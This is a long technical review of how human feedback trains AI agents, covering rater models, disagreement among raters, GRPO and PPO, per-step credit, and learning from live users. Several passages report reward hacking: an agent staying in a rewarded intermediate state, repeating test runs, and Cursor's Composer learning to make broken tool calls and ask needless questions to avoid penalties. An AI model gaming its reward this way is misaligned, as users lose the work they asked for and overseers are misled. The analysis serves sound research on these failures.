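Their example has a goal with a large reward and an intermediate stage before it with a reward of -1 per step. After reaching the goal, the agent has to wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and a full cycle takes 1,000 steps, so the agent can average about 0.1 per step. If the reward model mistakenly assigns the intermediate stage a reward of 5 per step, the agent maximizes its predicted reward by staying there forever. Its true reward is then -1 per step, the worst possible result.

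Something similar could happen if raters prefer attempts in which the coding agent runs the tests. They prefer these attempts because running tests leads to correct fixes, but a reward model might treat each run as valuable in itself. The agent could then earn more reward by running the tests repeatedly, even though it can finish the fix only once. A reward for getting closer to a fix would not cause this problem, because a needless test run makes no progress.

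Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for a three-state example, and rewarding the means to a goal can also be useful. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training with their learned reward sometimes worked better than training with the true reward because the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually came before success.

### What raters expect the agent to do next

To predict where an action will lead, raters also have to guess how capable the agent is. A short road beside a cliff is a good choice for a car that never slips, but a longer road away from the cliff is better for one that does. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters' beliefs about an agent's capabilities affect their preferences.

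Participants compared pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people were extremely confident in, so the effect in ordinary labelling is uncertain.

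In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied the agent's ability and the simulated rater's belief about it. When the agent always carried out its intended action, it scored an average of 7.92 if trained by a rater who knew this, and 3.47 if trained by a rater who expected it to act at random half the time. Accurate beliefs usually helped, but when 10% of the agent's actions were random, it scored higher with a rater who assumed it was perfect (3.11) than with one who knew the truth (1.47).

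The researchers recommend showing raters representative examples of the agent's current behaviour. For a coding agent, these should include failures, because a rater who has seen only its best work may prefer a sweeping rewrite that the agent can't carry out reliably. Choosing examples to push raters towards a particular answer would be manipulation.

### Teaching raters to fit the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept the formula and tried to change how people answer. They used a delivery game like the one in the earlier study and taught all participants its rewards. Some participants then saw each segment's summed reward or regret. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities, and for another group the researchers changed only the question.

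| Change | Target | People in target and control groups | Answers fit the target better? | Learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | Summed reward | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number on the screen | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Summed reward | 10 and 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
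| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Summed reward | 9 and 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9 and 9 | No clear change | Yes |

Training people to use regret did not carry over to a new game about piloting a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning another game was too demanding. Participants trained on regret reported more trouble focusing and following the method than those trained on summed reward. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained participants' answers already fitted regret fairly well. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret intuitively in future.

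Training people to judge by summed reward in the original game changed their answers, but the reward learned from those answers was worse. The researchers attribute this to information that the formula can't recover, such as the missing constant. Making people fit a formula more closely therefore doesn't help if the formula is unsuitable.

Most of these groups were very small, and the researchers judged the improvements in learned rewards from graphs rather than with statistical tests. The participants also knew the true reward, whereas raters of a real coding agent must decide for themselves what is good. Still, the wording of the question can matter. The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to use summed reward, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to use regret.

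In a version of the game with random events, another wording moved people towards the regret formula when the researchers had intended a different one. Developers should therefore test a new question before relying on it.

The contractors in the 2017 experiments were told to judge only what happened in the clip, which probably pushed their answers towards summed reward. Raters who are asked only "Which attempt is better?" may judge by a different criterion. Interfaces can also influence raters unintentionally. Cao and colleagues tested their method with five volunteers and showed them each segment's total reward as a reference, so the volunteers' 400 answers are weaker evidence of how people would judge without that number.

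### When raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that everyone judges by the same reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when raters' answers depend on *hidden context*. This is information that affects the rater but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity, their specialist knowledge or the instructions they followed.

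They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on users' choices would make it mention the grant less. This would slightly benefit most users but could seriously harm the students who need the money.

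The same thing could happen with the rearranged columns. Suppose eight of ten raters find the new order slightly easier to read, a benefit of 1 point each. The other two work in accounts, where the change breaks their software, a loss of 10 points each. The average effect is −1.2 points per person, but 80% of the raters prefer the new order. The Bradley–Terry formula would therefore give it a score 1.39 higher than the old one, since ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.

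Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the formula ranks three or more options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. If 55% of raters prefer fix A to B and B to C, while the other 45% prefer B to C and C to A, the formula ranks B first even though most raters prefer A.

| Fix | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
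| A | n/a | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | n/a | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | n/a | 22.5% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. If the developer leaves out C, A gets the highest reward instead. The reward can therefore depend on which weak attempts are in the dataset. Raters can also manipulate the result. If the 55% who favour A pretend that B is worse than C, A gets the highest reward.

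The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen options, so a real reward model will follow this rule only approximately. Disagreement is less harmful when it affects every option in the same way. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

### Remedies for disagreement

One remedy is to train a reward model that returns a range of possible scores instead of one number. A wide range suggests that people disagree or that important information is missing. The developer can inspect those cases, or make the agent cautious by rewarding it with a score near the bottom of the range.

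Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's public chatbot data. Raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the reward model's training data didn't show which standard they had used for each comparison. The researchers then gave the model pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer.

| Training data and scoring method | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
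|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, cautious score from a range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since using the average of the range instead made the reward model prefer harmful responses more often. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot with them. Cautious scoring can also give too much influence to people with extreme views. An agent trained this way might avoid a useful change because a few raters strongly disliked it.

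Summarising ratings by only their average and spread can hide that raters fall into distinct groups. If half of them give a fix 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, the average is 3, a score nobody chose. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that repeated ratings often form such clusters. Its reward model can represent a distribution with several peaks, and does so more often when people disagree strongly about an example.

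Developers can also keep disagreement in the training data instead of replacing it with the majority's choice. If 60% of raters prefer one fix, developers can set μ₁ to 0.6 and μ₂ to 0.4 in the loss. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses labels of this kind. These labels record the share of raters in the minority, but not how much the issue matters to them. Majority voting can under-represent particular social groups, according to earlier research that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews.

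An agent that works for one person may not need a reward that combines everyone's preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that infer a new person's preferences from a few of their comparisons. It assumes that everyone's reward depends on the same known features, with different weights. This might work for a developer who cares more than others about short edits, but not for one who cares about column order if the features don't include it.

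Some disagreement may not reflect real preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should ask whether people have a stable view before deciding how to combine their answers. Repeating some questions also helps, because raters who give the same answers each time but still disagree with each other probably have a reason for disagreeing.

Judgements about the rearranged columns differ because some shops use accounts software that requires a particular column order. The developer can add the required order to the reward model's input and collect comparisons from shops with and without that software. The reward model could then learn that rearranging the columns is harmless in some shops and breaks the accounts in others. This works better than averaging the conflicting judgements, but only for context that someone has thought to record.

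## Training on long sequences of actions

Once a reward model can score the agent's attempts, reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The change to the policy has to be limited because the reward model learned from a particular range of behaviour, and its scores become less reliable outside that range.

### The objective and its penalty

One formula covers both aims. In the general form that *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) gives, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

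J = average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The average is over tasks and over the policy's attempts at them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that difference. (This β has nothing to do with the one that measured a rater's reliability.)

Suppose that at one point in the export task, the starting model runs the tests with probability 0.2 and edits the code with probability 0.8, and training swaps these probabilities. The divergence at that point is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.083, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than that. The penalty covers every token (a word or word fragment) that the model writes, so many small changes can add up to a large penalty on a long task.

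The penalty is mainly meant to prevent reward hacking, but developers sometimes leave it out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Leaving it out is easier to justify when the reward comes from a test suite than when it comes from a reward model, because the tests apply the same checks however far the agent has drifted.

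### How a score changes the policy

Training has to work out how to adjust billions of parameters, but the score comes from outside the model. No formula shows how the reward would change if a parameter changed, because the shop's software and its tests lie in between. The *policy gradient* gets around this:

parameter change ∝ sum over actions of A × ∇ ln π(action | history)

Here π is the probability the policy gave to the action, and ∇ ln π is the direction to move the parameters in to make that action more likely. A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the attempt turned out than expected. The agent becomes more likely to repeat those actions if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

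This works because the probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the model's parameters. The developer therefore needs attempts and scores, but no model of how the software behaves. As Wolfe explains, the training program also ignores text returned by tools, so that the model isn't rewarded or penalized for words it didn't write.

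There are two common ways to estimate what reward to expect from an attempt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a second network, called a *critic*, to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead has the agent try the same task several times and compares each score with the average, so it needs no critic. Lambert notes that PPO usually subtracts the drift penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the training loss.

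### Four attempts at the export bug

Suppose the agent tries to fix the export bug four times, and the reward model gives the attempts scores of 8, 6, 5 and 1. The average is 5, and the standard deviation is √((9 + 1 + 0 + 16) / 4) = 2.55. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Score | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
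| Corrects the loop and adds a test | 8 | +3 | +1.18 |
| Corrects the loop but rewrites much of the file | 6 | +1 | +0.39 |
| Corrects the loop but rearranges the columns | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Never finds the fault | 1 | −4 | −1.57 |

The third attempt would break the accounts, but it has no effect on the policy because its score is average for this group. In a group of better attempts, the same score would be below average, and training would make the attempt less likely.

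Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Scores of 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9 would give the best attempt an advantage of 1.41, which is more than the clearly better fix gets in the table. A gap of 0.1 may just be noise in the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* uses a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide.

The program often makes several updates from the same group of attempts, so it needs a limit on how far they can go. For each action, it calculates ρ, the new probability divided by the probability at the time of the attempt, and maximises

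min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

With ε = 0.2, this group of attempts gives no incentive to raise a good action's probability by more than 20%. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the standard recipe for RLHF with GRPO, where a reward model supplies the scores.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, and this happens often on long tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, sampled attempts by a small model at several long tasks early in training, 96.5% of the attempts failed and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. A reward model trained on people's judgements could still rank the failures if the raters could tell which ones were closer to a solution.

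Long tasks also cause practical problems. When a trajectory becomes too long for the model to read, the system summarises the earlier part and splits the record into pieces. Attempts at the same task then produce different numbers of pieces of very different lengths, which makes group comparisons difficult. GLM-5.2's developers, whom Wolfe quotes, went back to PPO with a critic for this reason. Wolfe also describes AgentGym-RL, a training framework that limited agents to 8 turns at first, then 12, then 15. Agents that started with 10 turns improved quickly, but their training soon collapsed.

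### Fifty steps and one verdict

GRPO in its basic form gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose a coding agent takes 50 steps to fix a bug, gets each step right with probability 0.99, and fails if it makes any error. It succeeds 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). In 100 attempts, about 40 would fail, and any particular step would be wrong in only about one of them. Training on a failed attempt makes all 50 actions less likely, including the 48 or 49 that were right.

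These mistakes eventually average out, because right actions appear in successful attempts more often than wrong ones do, but this takes many attempts. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) cites a setup for fixing real bugs in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because agents can repair their errors. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every error in 50 failed trajectories and found 381, more than seven per trajectory. Excluding the one error that caused each failure, the agent later repaired 61.9% of the errors, and another 6.6% did no harm. If the agent in the example repaired half its errors, it would succeed about 78% of the time.

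Repairs make credit harder to assign, though. If the agent breaks the export code, then notices and restores it, a verdict of success rewards the mistake along with the repair. If the agent then fails the task for some other reason, the verdict penalises the repair.

Finding the step responsible for a failure is hard even for strong models. Qi and colleagues define this step as the earliest one at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. On 86 failed coding trajectories averaging about 120 steps, the best directly prompted models identified the right step 17.4% of the time. A more elaborate procedure, which tracks whether the agent repaired each error, reached 24.4%, or six more trajectories. On customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps, both approaches identified the right step about 53% of the time. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.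 People agreed fairly well on the coding trajectories (kappa of 0.67) and very well on the customer-service ones (0.91).

People can also label individual steps in more detail:

- Annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025) counted a step as correct if it made success more likely. They marked bad actions in successful attempts as well as good actions in failed ones.
- For *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators began with the failing test and worked backwards, asking at each point which earlier decision had led to the error.
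- Annotators for *CUADebug* (2026) also wrote down what the agent should have done instead, which is the most useful information for training.

Such labels take a lot of work to produce. *Failure as a Process* concluded that people could not label its more than 63,000 steps alone. In *ComputerSD* (2026), the "expert" that labelled 34,188 steps was an AI model, Kimi K3.

The most direct way to measure a step's effect is to restore the software to its state just before the step, try a different action and see how the attempt ends. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate if everything else stays the same. Reading the record of the attempt is less reliable. If the outcome depends on something the record leaves out, such as whether a server was overloaded, a reader may be unable to tell whether an action helped or hurt.

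However, restoring the state takes a lot of resources. Five reruns from each of 50 steps would add 250 runs per trajectory. The estimates would still be rough, because with five reruns and a true success rate of 60%, the standard error is 22 percentage points.

### Comparing trajectories, steps and groups of steps

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, looked for a unit between the whole trajectory and the single step. Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse behaviour without a separate reward model:

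loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(better)/π₀(better)] − β ln[π(worse)/π₀(worse)])

Here σ is the logistic function, π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the starting model. This is the comparison formula from the previous section, except that the score of a behaviour is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π₀. Reducing the loss makes the better behaviour more likely relative to the worse one.

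Gao and colleagues apply this loss to three kinds of pair:

- **Whole trajectories.** An expert's attempt is compared with a lower-scoring attempt by the starting model. An earlier method, ETO, uses only these pairs.
- **Single steps.** The starting model follows the expert up to some step, then chooses its own action and finishes the task. The pair consists of the two continuations from that step. IPR, another earlier method, works this way.
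- **Groups of steps.** A language model divides the expert's trajectory into subtasks, such as finding an object or using an appliance. For each one, the starting model produces an alternative of the same length from the same point.

The argument for grouping actions is that some make sense only together. An agent fetching an apple achieves nothing by opening the fridge unless it then takes the apple out. Estimates for single steps also rely on a few noisy reruns, whereas a group's combined effect is larger and easier to detect. HPL first trains on short groups with obvious differences, then adds longer groups with subtler differences.

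The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and database queries (InterCode-SQL). The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column averages six measures, some of which allow partial credit.

| Training | ALFWorld, new scenarios | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 19.5 | 8.5 | 29.6 |
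| Imitating the expert | 73.6 | 31.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 |
| Whole trajectories (ETO) | 77.9 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Single steps (IPR) | 78.1 | 33.7 | 67.2 | 63.8 |
| All three units (HPL) | 84.1 | 35.2 | 68.5 | 67.3 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. HPL added a useful amount on the household tasks but little elsewhere. The order of the training data also seems to matter more than the groups. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues mixed all the pairs from the start, and the average fell from 67.8 to 65.3, only about 1.5 points above IPR.

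The "expert" was GPT-4o, another language model, and the benchmarks scored the outcomes automatically, so no person judged any of this behaviour. HPL is preference learning only in that it uses pairs, and its results don't show how well people would compare groups of steps. Comparing groups of steps may still suit people. A developer could compare two ways of writing the failing test, both starting from the same copy of the repository, much faster than two complete trajectories.

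### Rewarding steps with a rubric

Another approach uses a rubric to give each step its own reward. In TRCA, a language model writes a rubric for each type of task before training. Each rubric has three kinds of item. Evidence items reward the agent for finding relevant information, execution items reward it for completing part of the task, and invalidity items penalise commands that can't run. For the export bug, the agent might be rewarded for opening the file with the faulty loop (evidence) and writing a test that fails (execution), and penalised for typing a malformed command (invalidity).

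If the agent earned a reward every time it met an item, it could collect rewards by opening the same file repeatedly. TRCA therefore combines two rewards:

step reward = 0.2 × (items met at this step) + 0.8 × (items met for the first time)

Suppose there are four evidence items. Meeting one for the first time earns 0.25, and meeting it again earns 0.05. Twenty needless repeats would therefore earn as much as meeting all four items once. The smaller reward for repeats weakens the incentive for the endless test runs that worried Marklund and colleagues, but doesn't remove it. Rewarding only new items would remove it, but doing so lowered a small model's success rate on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%.

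For each step, TRCA then adds up the rewards from that step onwards, including the reward for the final outcome, and compares the totals of steps taken in similar situations. The agent can therefore learn from a group in which every attempt failed. An analysis by people and a language model found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA succeeded on 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 83.3% for GRPO. On WebShop, TRCA reached 83.8% and GRPO 75.0%. GraphGPO, the strongest alternative that Zhang and colleagues tested, scored 93.3% on ALFWorld and 80.3% on WebShop. TRCA's advantage over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is within the variation between runs.

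The rewards in these experiments were automatic, and people only helped to analyse the failures. People could write the rubrics instead, and they should probably contribute to the rubrics for a coding agent, because a language model without information about the accounts software would have no basis for including an item about column order.

Training can also reward individual steps without a rubric, by comparing attempts in which the agent faced the same situation but chose different actions. One task rarely provides enough matching situations, so *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) extends these comparisons across tasks. It uses hand-written rules to identify actions with the same function, such as picking up the object that the task requires.

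In one failed shopping attempt, the agent selected the blanket size the customer wanted, but the choice received negative credit when compared only with choices within that task. When BLPO also included similar choices from other tasks, such as shirt sizes and shoe colours, the choice received positive credit. The only rewards were 10 points for success and a small penalty for malformed output, so this training again used no human feedback.

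A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 79.4% of WebShop tasks when trained with BLPO and 66.1% when trained with GRPO. The TRCA paper reported 75.0% for GRPO with the same model, so these figures can't show whether BLPO or TRCA is better.

### Correcting only the actions that caused a failure

An agent can learn from a low reward that a step was bad, but not what it should have done instead. In *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the model reads its failed trajectory, chooses up to three steps that contributed to the failure and writes a correction for each. The program then shows the model the history up to each chosen step together with the correction, which changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible actions. Training moves the model towards these new probabilities when it sees only the history, so it learns to act as if it had received the correction.

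The program updates the model only on the chosen steps. The researchers compared this with applying feedback in other places, using a 4-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks. BFCL v3 tests models on sequences of function calls, and AppWorld tests them on tasks across simulated apps. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 6.0 |
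| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 31.6 | 7.5 |
| Feedback applied to the whole trajectory | 30.8 | 9.7 |
| Reward and hint for every step | 28.3 | 7.7 |
| Correction at the first relevant step | 36.3 | 16.5 |
| Corrections at up to three relevant steps | 41.9 | 18.5 |

Each training update also took less than half as long with corrections to a few steps as with feedback on every step. In a separate test without training, the researchers inserted the same advice either at the start of a new attempt or just before the step it concerned. On BFCL v3, the advice raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points when given at the start and by 8.7 when given just before the relevant step.

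In the main experiment, the model wrote all its own corrections. When a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote them, success on BFCL v3 rose to 48.6%, so better corrections seem to produce a better agent. GPT-5.4-mini also checked whether the smaller model had chosen the right steps. The two models picked the same step 85.4% of the time for explicit errors, such as a failed function call, but only 57.4% of the time for mistakes in reasoning. Nobody compared either model's choices with a person's.

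This method would probably work well with human feedback too. The developer's remark about the format file contains a correction, so the program could insert it as written just before the agent rearranged the columns. Yeo and colleagues did not test this, and the remark would help only if the model could act on it.

### Guiding an agent for more than 30 hours

*Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces APOLLO, a system in which people help to train an agent for AI research tasks such as cleaning a dataset or designing a reward function. One attempt can last more than 30 hours, much of which the agent spends waiting for other models to train. Recording a full human demonstration would be very expensive, and an agent working alone rarely succeeds.

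APOLLO lets an annotator check on the agent occasionally. The interface shows the agent's actions, its terminals, the files it has changed and its web searches. The annotator can type advice at any time, and the system delivers it with the next observation, after the agent finishes its current step. The instructions encourage annotators to give general advice, such as how to find the required data format in the documentation, rather than write the configuration file for the agent.

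Two annotators guided Claude Sonnet 4 through 18 training tasks. They might check every 10 minutes while the agent was writing a training script but only every 6 hours while the script was running, and they could leave it unmonitored while they slept. Over 30 hours, they could make between 5 and 180 checks, which would take between 25 minutes and 15 hours if each check took five minutes. The time saved therefore depends heavily on how often the agent needs help.

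Fu and colleagues then used the trajectories to train another model, GLM-4.5, by imitation. A rule excluded actions that had produced error messages, and a language model excluded others that it rated as poor or that contradicted the annotators' advice. GLM-4.5 wasn't trained to imitate the excluded actions, but they remained in the trajectories as context. APOLLO therefore uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, and people's advice affects the agent by improving the examples it imitates.

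The researchers tested the result on 20 other research tasks, scored from 0 for a baseline solution to 100 for beating the reference solution.

| Model | Average final score |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 before training | 11.85 |
| Trained on attempts without human advice | 12.66 |
| Trained with advice, but without excluding bad actions | 18.46 |
| Trained with both (APOLLO) | 21.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.01 |

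On these figures, human advice raised the score by 9.2 points, or 73%, compared with training on attempts without it. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 28%, which doesn't match the table.

The improvement varied widely between tasks. One task, on which the score rose from 22.90 to 75.69, accounts for about a quarter of the overall improvement on GLM-4.5. On tasks about filtering data, the model trained without human advice scored 37.74, close to APOLLO's 40.32. Tasks about expanding a dataset contributed most to the benefit of advice. There, advice mainly prevented training from making the model worse. Training without it cut the score from 25.49 to 6.87, while APOLLO scored 23.27.

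APOLLO was tested on only 20 tasks, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the result is still good evidence that occasional advice can help on very long tasks. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the annotators' time would have been better used ranking finished attempts. Ranking looks unattractive for tasks this long, though, because four 30-hour attempts would take 120 hours of machine time before anyone could compare them, and an early mistake could spoil all four. An annotator who notices the mistake in the second hour can correct the agent before it wastes the other 28 hours.

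## Learning from users after release

Nearly all the feedback described so far came from people a developer had asked to judge an agent's work. Once an agent is in use, people constantly react to it without being asked. They keep or undo an edit, repeat a request, complain or give up. These reactions are cheap to collect and come from people who know what they wanted. But users react in order to get their own work done, so a developer who trains on their reactions has to infer what each one implies about the agent.

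### Accepting or ignoring a suggestion

Tab, a feature of Cursor's code editor, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor turns programmers' responses into a reward.

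Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

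0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

With a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, the expected reward is positive only when p, the probability of acceptance, is above 25%. At 20%, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 on average, so the model does better by showing nothing. At 30%, it earns 0.225 − 0.175 = +0.05. Three rejections cancel out one acceptance, so Cursor's choice of rewards sets how many rejected suggestions it will tolerate for each useful one. A developer who wanted a threshold of 40% could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4.

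The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code. Trained with this reward, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and ignore 49 instead of 70.

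### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

A user who presses Tab is making a quick judgment about a small edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor applies the same idea of learning from real use to Composer, its coding agent. Composer had mainly learned from simulated coding tasks. A simulation can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person directing the agent is much harder to imitate. Training on real use avoids this problem.

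Each training cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version on its own benchmarks and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The next cycle uses reactions to that version.

The cycle has to be short because the policy gradient requires *on-policy* data, which comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Once an update has changed how the agent edits code, reactions to the old version mostly concern edits that the new version wouldn't make. Training on those reactions for too long can also strengthen a habit beyond the point where it helps. Cursor doesn't report how much fresh data improves the result, but Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, measured something similar at Meta,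 where they train chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A model trained on conversations with the latest version scored 10.6% higher on a measure of how much active users engaged with it than a model trained on conversations with earlier versions.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the new training on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. The number of agent edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't report the number of users, the margins of error or the starting rates. It also doesn't explain how long an edit had to stay in the code to count, or how it recognised a dissatisfied message.

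If these are relative changes, they are small. If 10% of follow-up messages had expressed dissatisfaction before, the new rate would be 9.69%, or about three fewer complaints per thousand messages. Roughly 70,000 independent messages in each group would be just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for a difference of that size, and Cursor probably had far more. The improvement may well be real, but nobody outside the company can check.

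It is also unclear whether the reward included the same two measures. If it did, the test shows that training improved the measures it targeted, which is weaker evidence that users were better off. For example, the export fix with the rearranged columns would score well on both measures until the accounts department complained at the end of the month.

### Two ways the agent avoided a bad score

Cursor found two cases in which Composer had learned to exploit gaps in the reward. In both, the agent could avoid a penalty by not attempting the work.

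**Broken tool calls.** Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command, so the agent could be penalised for a failed attempt but not for a broken call. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task where the agent succeeds 20% of the time, a real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Training therefore made real attempts at hard tasks less likely and broken calls relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as examples of bad behaviour.

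**Needless questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, so the agent could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised, though it doesn't explain how it changed the reward.

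A reward of zero for showing nothing works well for Tab, because the programmer keeps typing and loses very little. Someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug loses time if the agent does nothing, so a reward for agents needs to penalize inaction.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in a simulation, but also more likely to be caught, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate it. Each exploit, they say, then serves as a bug report. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which no user wants. But Cursor caught the needless questions by watching a graph of edit rates. The argument also doesn't cover behaviour that users like at the time and regret later.

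### Scores and corrections from a reply

A written reply can tell the agent what to do differently. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells the agent it should have checked the file first, much like the developer's remark about the format file. The paper's system trains the model behind OpenClaw, a personal agent, while people use it.

After each reply, a judge model reads the agent's last action together with the user's response and extracts up to two signals:

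- **A score.** The judge votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority becomes the reward. Repeating a request counts as dissatisfaction even if the user doesn't complain.
- **A correction.** If the reply explains what should have been different, the judge condenses it into a short hint. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" provides a score but no hint.

The model is then trained to respond as if it had seen the hint, which is used much as Yeo and colleagues used the model's own corrections. A poor hint can change the model's behaviour so much that training becomes unstable. The system therefore compares several hints and keeps the one that gives the most overlap between the model's most likely words with the hint and without it.

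The researchers tested this with three users played by another language model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent's first response suited the user three times in a row.

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
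|---|---|---|
| Scores and corrections | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Memory tool (Mem0), no training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

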